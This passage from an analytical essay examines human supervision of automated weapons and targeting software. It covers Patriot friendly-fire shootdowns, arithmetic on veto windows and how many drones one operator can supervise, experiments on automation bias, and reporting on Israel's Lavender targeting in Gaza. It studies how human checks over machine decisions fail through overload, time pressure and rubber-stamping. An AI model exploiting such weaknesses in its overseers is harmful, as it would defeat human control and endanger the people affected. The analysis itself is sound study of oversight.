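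Two other decisions show that crews could decline to fire. About 100 miles south of Echo, Alpha Battery saw the symbol for White's companion aircraft change from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. Alpha had more time because it was farther back, and its officers waited to examine the data despite orders to launch. The next day, Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with headquarters. Echo had authority to fire but held back because its officers no longer trusted the system. These details come from anonymous sources, but if they are accurate, the battery learned to doubt the system only after one more death, since its training had not taught it to. Holding fire was also risky, because one of the fifteen missiles might have been real.

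Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters, for failing to abort the missile after launch. Both can be true if commanders rejected the recommendation. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair because the board was judging the officer by what everyone learned afterwards.

### Why the crews believed the screen

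In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who had warned against reliance on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. His team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train.

They concluded that the trouble had started long before the war. Tests had repeatedly shown that the Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. Developers had not fully fixed the faults in later software, and training and procedures did not cover them. Everyone assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but no test had checked whether they could.

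The success claimed in 1991 encouraged crews to trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of drills with a known right answer, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in the most important positions. Each upgrade had also shifted operators from controlling engagements towards monitoring them. The Army's own board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He adds that officials were satisfied they had "positive human control" even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

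Hawley had predicted this kind of accident, so he had some stake in how it was explained. He also concedes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error people will make much better than when or how often. The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors, several of which had nothing to do with the Patriot crew. The Defense Science Board put the failure of the encrypted IFF system first, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed a weakness so familiar from exercises. *Machine Failing* (2024), which includes the Patriot shootdowns among its four cases, traces such accidents to how the military buys and develops software. Hawley would agree with much of this. His team warned against putting too much blame on the operators, who had done what the Army taught them.

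The Defense Science Board reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, against nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. If the software mislabelled one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would be right about friendly aircraft 99.975 per cent of the time, but it would still produce about ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew who believed every missile symbol would then be wrong more than half the time. The real error rate isn't public, but even a very accurate classifier can give poor warnings when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

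### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. A battery needed specific permission from Air Force controllers. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile will often arrive before the permission does, so the rule effectively removed the Patriot from the war. Luckily, the batteries faced no more Iraqi missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

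The Army also replaced the standby workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Under this setting, the system again needs the operator's explicit consent before it attacks a track. The change also removed the ambiguity in the order that had probably killed White. It fit the Defense Science Board's call for more operator involvement, supported by new displays, software and training.

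The training proved harder to change. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question the computer's labels. But in a 2006 test of new software, meant partly to correct the wartime faults, Hawley's colleagues saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft that were "all-too-frequent" and similar to the real ones. In 2011 Hawley quoted a finding by Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, that the Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. By 2017 courses were not substantially longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, and similar errors still occurred when a test departed from its script.

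The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and gave operators a better way to withhold fire, but it did much less to help them learn to judge when they should.

### How speed uses up the veto window

Some engagements leave so little time that even an excellent crew could not judge them. An example with invented numbers shows how the time available for a veto shrinks. A radar detects an object 25 km away, coming straight in at 700 metres per second. The interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and must meet the object at least 5 km out, so it needs five seconds to get there. Tracking and classification take eight seconds before the operator has anything to judge.

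| | Object at 700 m/s | Object at 1,400 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the object covers while the interceptor flies | 3.5 km | 7 km |
| Object's distance at the last possible launch | 8.5 km | 12 km |
| Time from detection to the last launch | 23.6 s | 9.3 s |
| Time left for the human after classification | 15.6 s | 1.3 s |

Doubling the object's speed halves its approach time but cuts the human's time to decide by about 92 per cent. The object covers 20 km between detection and the closest acceptable interception, which takes 28.6 seconds at the lower speed and 14.3 at the higher. Classification and the interceptor's flight take 13 seconds in both cases, so the human has 15.6 seconds at the lower speed and 1.3 at the higher. The human has no time to decide if the object travels at a little over 1,500 metres per second.

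By the same calculation, the human would have about 19 seconds if the radar could detect the faster object at 50 km, more than in the original case. Cutting classification to four seconds would give them only 5.3 seconds. An operator able to abort the interceptor in flight would gain up to five seconds more. However, a crew trained to engage early gives up time that the object's distance and speed would allow.

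If the Board is right, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about four times as long to decide as the operator in the slower example, and they still made the wrong decision.

### Ship and base defence

Navies have accepted on-the-loop control for decades in weapons such as the Phalanx gun and the automatic settings of Aegis, and national rules allow it. The case for it is that waiting for approval is dangerous and that these weapons defend a limited area against a few types of target. Hawley himself agrees that a mass missile attack clearly requires high automation. Operators who insisted on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed, and he also considers too little trust in the machine a failure.

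This reply is convincing for a short-range gun shooting at something about to hit the ship, because few friendly aircraft have any reason to be there and the crew can keep others away. It is less convincing for a long-range system. The Patriot also had a short list of targets in 2003, namely ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. But friendly aircraft were also within reach of its radar, and the computer could misidentify them as one of those targets. For an area to be safe, the defenders therefore have to control what flies in it, as well as mark its boundary on a map.

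How well people supervise a weapon also depends on the organisation operating it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways. Hawley counts nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks among the organisations that stay reliable under pressure, and says that Patriot units do not meet that standard. In December 2024, however, the Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

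Another case is less clear. In March 2026, Kuwait shot down three American F-15s without killing anyone. *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (New Lines Magazine, 2026) treats the incident as a warning about high-tech weapons. But the shootdowns are evidence against on-the-loop control only if an automated system misidentified the jets and a supervisor failed to stop it.

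Hypersonic weapons, a newer threat, travel at more than five times the speed of sound, or roughly 1,700 metres per second, which would leave the operator in the example above no time to act. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) would still require the operator's active consent except when there is almost no time to give it. They also want the automation to warn the operator as it approaches its limits, so that it doesn't fail suddenly. These design proposals are sensible, but the article reports no trial showing that they work.

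Drones are much slower and can arrive in large numbers. In the same example, the operator would have over six minutes to judge a single drone flying at 50 metres per second. If a hundred arrived together, one person judging them all would have less than four seconds for each.

In both situations, the most useful human decision may be when to switch automatic mode on and off. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but crews in Iraq used it through 30 days of fighting with only nine missiles to stop and many friendly aircraft in the sky.

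## Experiments on how many weapons a person can supervise and how far they trust the machine

Each Predator, an American military drone, needed a crew of two. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) explains that the Pentagon wanted to reverse that ratio so that one person could run several aircraft. Researchers have since used simulators to study how many vehicles one person can supervise and how readily people accept a computer's suggestions. They can measure what accident investigators have to reconstruct, such as how long a drone waited for its operator or how often people gave up a correct answer because a computer disagreed. However, the volunteers sat at desks and were not under fire.

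### The fan-out formula

Engineers call the number of vehicles that one person can handle the "fan-out", or FO. The basic formula was developed for ground robots:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before it stops performing acceptably. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can give three other drones 20 seconds each while it flies. One person can therefore manage four drones.

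This assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and that two drones never need help at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds for attention, the same operator can manage only 2.5 drones, or two in practice. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as part of the interaction time.

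The second formula is a rough penalty for delay. It doesn't exactly describe how operators spend their time, since someone who keeps one drone waiting may be fully occupied with another. Cummings and Mitchell say the formula gives an upper limit and should not be used to predict an exact number.

The formula has a more serious limitation when applied to weapons, because it treats waiting as lost efficiency. A surveillance drone that has to wait an extra minute just keeps circling. But a weapon that attacks unless someone vetoes it will go ahead with the attack if the wait is longer than the veto window.

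### Why the queue grows faster than the load

People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so problems that arrive together form a queue. Suppose again that a supervisor needs 20 seconds to check a target. If three targets arrive a minute apart, none of them waits. If all three arrive at once, the second waits 20 seconds and the third waits 40, for a total of 60 seconds. If six arrive at once, the total is 300 seconds, which is five times as much waiting for twice as many targets. In general, *n* simultaneous targets produce a total wait of IT × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

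If the supervisor has 30 seconds to veto each attack, they can finish checking only one target, however many arrive together. Two out of three attacks go ahead without a full check in the smaller group, and five out of six in the larger one.

Queues also form when targets arrive at random. If every check takes the same time, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of IT × *u*/(2(1 − *u*)), where *u* is the share of the supervisor's time that checking takes up. For 20-second checks, the results are:

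| Share of time spent checking | Targets per minute | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 10 seconds |
| 70% | 2.1 | 23 seconds |
| 90% | 2.7 | 90 seconds |
| 95% | 2.85 | 190 seconds |

Raising the rate from 2.1 to 2.7 targets a minute increases the load by less than a third but almost quadruples the wait. The supervisor still has six free seconds in every minute, so a commander who judges workload by spare time will notice the problem late. In combat the wait may be longer, because an enemy can send everything at once.

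The experiments fit this pattern reasonably well. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

### Tests with drones and missiles

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of them serving officers or trainees from an officer training programme. After 90 minutes to two hours of training, each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air-defence sites. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table, and the next showed it as a timeline. The third added recommendations for avoiding busy periods. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

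Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Problems that the operator had not noticed caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. For example, operators forgot that a drone was circling over its target or let one fly into a threatened area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent for the people with a veto and by as much as 67 per cent for the others.

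The recommendations backfired in the harder session, where operators who received them fixated on tidying the future schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing at that moment. "Attentional tunnelling" also came up as a problem in separate interviews with 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators.

With three people per version, any comparison is tentative. The results also measure delay, which was unsurprisingly shorter when the computer did the arming and firing. They don't show whether the people with a veto would have stopped an attack on the wrong target.

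A larger test involved the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was designing so that controllers could redirect it in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain write that the Navy foresaw up to 128 missiles in one strike. They had 42 Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Research on air traffic controllers had found a similar decline when the number of aircraft rose from 10 or 11 to 17.

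Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared this result with others from the period. Some of the studies in their review show how the number changed with what the computer took over:

| Simulated vehicles | Who handled navigation | Who made decisions about the mission | Most that one person handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | The person | The person | 1 |
| Combat drones | The computer suggested, the person approved | The computer suggested, the person approved | 4 |
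| Search munitions | The computer | The person approved or could veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | The computer | The computer suggested, the person approved | 12 |

They wrote that a person's capacity rises to between eight and 12 vehicles only when the person can veto the computer's decisions about navigation or the mission instead of having to approve them. Their own comparison gives weak support for the claim about the mission, because the people with 12 missiles still approved the computer's suggestions there. They had given up navigation instead. If that explains the higher number, armed forces could give each person many more weapons without taking away the decision to attack.

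These numbers are a poor basis for a safe staffing ratio. The reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, and the original researchers had generally relied on expert observation to decide whether someone was coping. The missile controllers received their targets from others and had to choose a missile for each one, but they did not have to establish whether the target was real, which could take much longer. More recent work has not settled the question. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, estimates for automated vehicles and robots still range from two to 12, largely because most researchers have not separated watching vehicles from intervening.

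### Approval against veto

Requiring people to approve every attack should at least make them think about each one. Some early experiments supported this. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues summarise tests with up to four drones in which people performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more when the computer needed their approval than when they could only veto.

But the same review describes an experiment in which operators approved plans proposed by simulated combat drones. The proposals were usually correct, and the operators came to accept them out of habit. At the higher levels of automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets.

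Research sponsored by the US Army produced a result that favours the veto. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation in which pedestrians crossed a robot's path and software chose the robot's response under a set of rules. The software was right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. Sometimes participants had to approve or change its choice, sometimes the choice went ahead unless they vetoed it, and sometimes they had no say.

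People with a veto did best overall. They corrected many of the poor software's choices and mostly left the good software alone. People who had to approve each choice second-guessed the good software too often. They trusted this arrangement more than full autonomy, but their decisions were worse than those the software made by itself.

An earlier experiment used model vehicles in a miniature Iraqi city. Operators working manually were 37 per cent accurate at spotting possible targets and stopping the robot, compared with 67 per cent for the automatic system. People were still useful for identifying what the robot had found, unless they had too much else to do. The software was better than people at choosing the right action under the rules, and some human overrides seem to have made things worse.

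These results seriously undermine the assumption that adding a human decision always makes a system safer, because a person who can correct the machine's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right. But the robots in these experiments were not choosing people to kill, and the experimenters' rules determined the correct answer. Even the better software made one mistake in ten, so participants had plenty of practice at noticing mistakes, whereas a Patriot crew might see hundreds of correct symbols before a wrong one. Research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The veto might therefore have worked less well with better software.

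The experiments also compare only people who were present and paying attention, so they don't measure the protection that requiring approval gives when the operator is asleep or cut off.

### Does better advice lead to better decisions?

A computer can influence an attack without controlling the weapon, by suggesting what a person should do. Cummings and Guerlain studied this while the Tactical Tomahawk was in development. They asked 64 engineering students to choose a missile from a printed table for a new target. In one version, icons marked the computer's suggestions. More help from the computer did not necessarily improve performance, and the test showed a risk of automation bias. In their design, they kept automation to a minimum for this decision.

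A computer can quickly rule out missiles that have too little fuel or the wrong warhead. But the best missile for a target may depend on something only the controller knows, such as an intelligence forecast that a more important target is about to appear. A controller who accepts the computer's suggestion without thinking loses the benefit of that knowledge.

In other laboratory work, Cummings found that people were still likely to approve a computer's recommendations when the system was unreliable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues thought it unsurprising, given this, that Patriot crews under the stress of combat had not vetoed the computer's mistakes. (They put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds, which matches neither the RAF Board's figure for the Tornado nor Hawley's.)

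These experiments are dated, since they used decision aids from the 2000s. More recent evidence comes from surveys in which people receive advice described as coming from AI. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Their reliance on the AI followed a Dunning-Kruger pattern, named after the finding that people with a little knowledge of a subject tend to be overconfident. At higher levels of knowledge about AI, participants judged better when to rely on it. However, only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the survey included few knowledgeable people.

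### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the survey with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants first learned to recognise an aircraft by its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and sometimes saw only part of the aircraft. After each answer, most received a second opinion, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. They described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still going through that process. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so its accuracy did not depend on the adviser's identity or description.

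The cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the public. The paper gives two sets of figures, 14 against 23 per cent and 6.5 against 11.6 per cent, and the relative gap is similar in both. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9 per cent of 1,592 trials. That analysis covered only the easier aircraft, for which participants could have checked the answer against the guide.

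Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets, but they switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the survey described it as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it did not. This description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the system deserved. They suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but concede that they cannot prove it.

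A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, which may be the main reason they resisted bad advice. In the practice rounds, before anyone saw advice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can recognise the aircraft themselves.

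The cadets were sensible to give more weight to a system described as well tested, but in this experiment the description was worthless and they had no way of finding that out. Patriot crews in 2003 had also been told to trust their system. Soldiers' trust in what the army says about a weapon's testing is only as well founded as the testing is good and the description honest.

The experiment does show that future officers don't simply accept a computer's output. Although the cadets were more excited about AI than the public was, they were also more doubtful that it is more accurate than humans. But they had no radar screen to watch and no commander waiting for an answer, and nobody could die if they were wrong. They were also volunteers, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part.

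### Time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on automation when they are short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite one study in which people relied on it more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. People in the second study may have relied on it less because reading and weighing advice also takes time. In an experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people under time pressure used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

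Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images. The task was medical, but the participants were professionals doing work they knew.

AI made the experts more accurate overall and partly offset the harm done by the time limit. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right alone became wrong by following the AI's wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's figure, but it did not make them more frequent.

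Researchers measure this pull with the "weight of advice":

Weight = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first judgement did, and more when time was short.

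This could matter for military decisions that involve an estimate, such as how many civilians are in a building. A planner might reject the software's figure and still choose one too close to it. An operator deciding whether to fire has only two options, so the larger errors Rosbach and colleagues found under time pressure may not occur when the decision is whether to veto an attack.

There is also no simple answer to who should decide under time pressure. Kahn and colleagues point out that distrust of a good system can do as much harm as excessive trust, and use the Vincennes as their example. They write that Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification, but Aegis could not identify aircraft types. A better example is the group in Barnes and colleagues' simulation that kept correcting software that was right nine times out of ten.

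### What might reduce over-reliance

One remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. This should give them something to compare the advice with, and it lets an army see how often they abandon a correct answer. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, all the participants answered before seeing any advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer. The results don't show how much the order helped, because nobody saw the advice first.

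Independent judgement also takes time. In the fan-out example, adding ten seconds to each 20-second interaction reduces the number of drones one person can supervise from four to three, even when no drone has to wait for attention. A forced delay before approval has much the same effect, so it suits only targets that can wait.

Explanations might help a person see why the machine is wrong, but they can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs make users question the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

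It also helps if a warning is easy to check. Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervising several robots scanned for targets better when their software gave false alarms than when it missed problems. They could dismiss a false alarm with a glance at the map, but when the software missed problems, they had to keep watching the map themselves. Earlier research had found the opposite, that frequent false alarms did more harm because operators stopped believing the system. The experiment supports giving operators a quick and separate source of evidence, which a Patriot crew facing a false missile track largely lacked.

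More information on the screen does not always help, though. In another of these experiments, the researchers added a display showing how far a group of robots was from the best way to trap a moving target. The display made little difference, apparently because people could already get what they needed from the ordinary map.

Experience probably helps as well. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided judgements, depended less on the AI. Those who were more confident while using the AI depended on it more. An officer judging whether a crew can supervise a weapon should therefore test how well the crew performs without the machine's answer, not just ask how comfortable they feel with the system. Even very good training has limits, since CSET concludes from the histories of Airbus and Boeing that interface design can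 contribute to automation bias in highly trained pilots.

None of this deals directly with how rare errors may be. Suppose an operator reviews 100 targets a day from software that is wrong once in a thousand. The operator will meet one real error every ten days on average, and if they miss it, they may never find out. A commander could add two known false targets a day, so that the operator meets about 21 errors every ten days and the commander learns how many of the added ones get through.

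Planted targets would have to be impossible to fire on and resemble the software's actual mistakes. Otherwise operators might learn to spot the commander's fakes and still approve the software's errors. The experiments described here did not test this method, so its effect on a real crew would have to be measured before anyone relied on it.

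## Lavender and the approval of machine-made target lists in Gaza

Israel began bombing Gaza on 7 October 2023, after fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostage. Israeli intelligence used decision-support systems to find people and buildings to attack. This software proposes or ranks targets but does not itself release a weapon. A person had to approve each strike, so a human was formally in the loop.

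The best-known account of how that approval worked is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), which +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used the software.

### Three systems

Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be an active member of the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied group. The software was trained on data about known members and searched for the same features in everyone else. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had given examples of such features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address.

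Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks that Lavender probably relies on "positive unlabeled learning", in which software is trained on some people labelled as militants and many more with no label, but none confirmed as civilians. The features Lavender uses can also mislead in a war, because people who keep changing their phone or address may simply be fleeing the bombing (*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, 2026). A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to mark civilians like them.

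The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and other structures, including tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants. According to the NZ Herald, an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer then adds it to the "target bank", the military's store of approved targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 war the machine produced 100 in one day.

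A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of people already on a target list and alerted an officer when one of them entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. The tool had no way to correct a mistake by Lavender, so if Lavender had marked the wrong man, it still alerted the officer when that man came home.

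### Twenty seconds a name

According to Abraham's sources, officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that it had marked 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

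A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. He checked that the target was a man, usually by listening to a recording of the target's voice. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

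Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill. But two of the sources said that during the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, without weighing each case.

### The military's reply and later evidence

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. According to the military, analysts had to verify each target independently, and commanders had to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. The military also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

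That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom Abraham identifies as "Col. Yoav". The speaker described software, first used in 2021, that rated people by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, but insisted that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that he may have meant another tool built on the same technology. Either way, the military had software of the kind it later denied using, though it may have given it up before the denial.

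Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts. The remaining disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the military described what its directives required, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts can be true if the army had a rule that analysts must verify every target and some units ignored it.

The best later evidence on how officers used Lavender comes from a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). It drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Three officers said that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. Other units confirmed someone only if officers overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing.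 The military replied that relying on Lavender alone was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* described the investigation as confirming and deepening what +972 and other Israeli media had reported. The investigation did confirm that some officers relied on Lavender alone, but Kingsley found that the amount of checking depended on the unit, whereas Abraham's sources had described a sweeping authorisation. Neither account shows how many of the 37,000 names got only the short check.

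More testimony came out in 2026 in *Naza*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor based on soldiers' accounts. It won a prize at the Venice film festival, according to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with two researchers who had published a paper on Lavender that June. The film adds witnesses but is not an independent check on Abraham's reporting, because he also made the film. +972 has since claimed that the military recorded everyone it killed on the software's recommendation as a "terrorist". This claim comes second-hand from TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile report by Turkey's state broadcaster. If it is true, the military could not have learned Lavender's error rate from its own records of the strikes.

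The central figures are still based on testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the systems. It cites an October 2022 UN Human Rights Council resolution that warns against relying on machine learning and unrepresentative data in the use of force, but the Council adopted it a year before the war, so it is not a finding about Lavender.

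### What a short check can catch

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. One officer could finish in 26 eight-hour days. If 10 per cent of the names are wrong, the list contains 3,700 people who should not be on it. Suppose the officer approves every name unless the check reveals a mistake. Then:

Wrong approvals = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of names, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the share of those errors that the check can catch.

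| Share of errors the check catches (*c*) | Wrong names approved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,700 |
| 0.1 | 3,330 |
| 0.5 | 1,850 |
| 0.9 | 370 |

If the officer checks only the target's sex, *c* can't be higher than the share of wrongly marked people who are women. The check would catch a militant's wife who was using his phone. But the officers also described errors involving militants' male relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and police and civil defence workers who communicated in similar ways to militants. For men in these groups, *c* is zero, however carefully the officer listens to the target's voice. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man. If he is right, *c* was below one half overall, and probably much lower.

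Giving B. a full minute for the same check would have changed very little, because he needed different information, such as what the man said about himself on the phone.

The 10 per cent figure is uncertain too. A sample of 400, for instance, would be compatible with a true error rate of about 7 to 13 per cent, or 2,600 to 4,800 wrong names. But unlike the Patriot's error rates, the figure takes account of how rare militants are in the population, because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked.

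A bigger problem is that the sample tested the list at only one setting. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. This added people with lower scores, who were more likely to have been misidentified if the scores were informative at all. B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers.

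The standard for a correct answer is also unclear. Abraham writes in one place that the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a civil servant might count as correct by the first standard but be an unlawful target by the second.

None of this shows how many people were killed by mistake. The military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and many of its strikes on homes also killed the target's family.

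### Where the hurry came from

A Patriot crew has little time because a missile may be about to hit it, whereas most people on Lavender's list were suspected junior militants, and according to Abraham the army usually attacked them at home at night. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls the shortage of time in such a case "induced", because superiors press people to keep pace with the software. The paper contrasts this with the "inherent" shortage in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch.

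There is good evidence of this pressure to produce targets. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force had used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days, and five said that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of new ones each day. An intelligence source quoted by Amoroso and colleagues said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. Another of Abraham's sources once added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Because officers responded to a shortage of targets by adding more, faster checking did not give anyone more time per name.

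The army also seems to have had enough staff time for a better check. If B. reviewed 60 names a day, the checks took him 20 minutes. He presumably had other duties, but an eight-hour day would have allowed eight minutes for each name. Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. If 200 of them had spent 15 minutes on every name Lavender marked, the work would have taken each of them about 46 hours, or less than six working days. Some checks would have taken longer, because an officer might have to wait for a suspect to say something revealing. But a source who defended the army's reliance on Lavender told Abraham that, for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

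Officers could also establish who someone was well before he went home. Information about whether he was still in the house and who was with him quickly went out of date. Yet eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the estimate of civilian risk and the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

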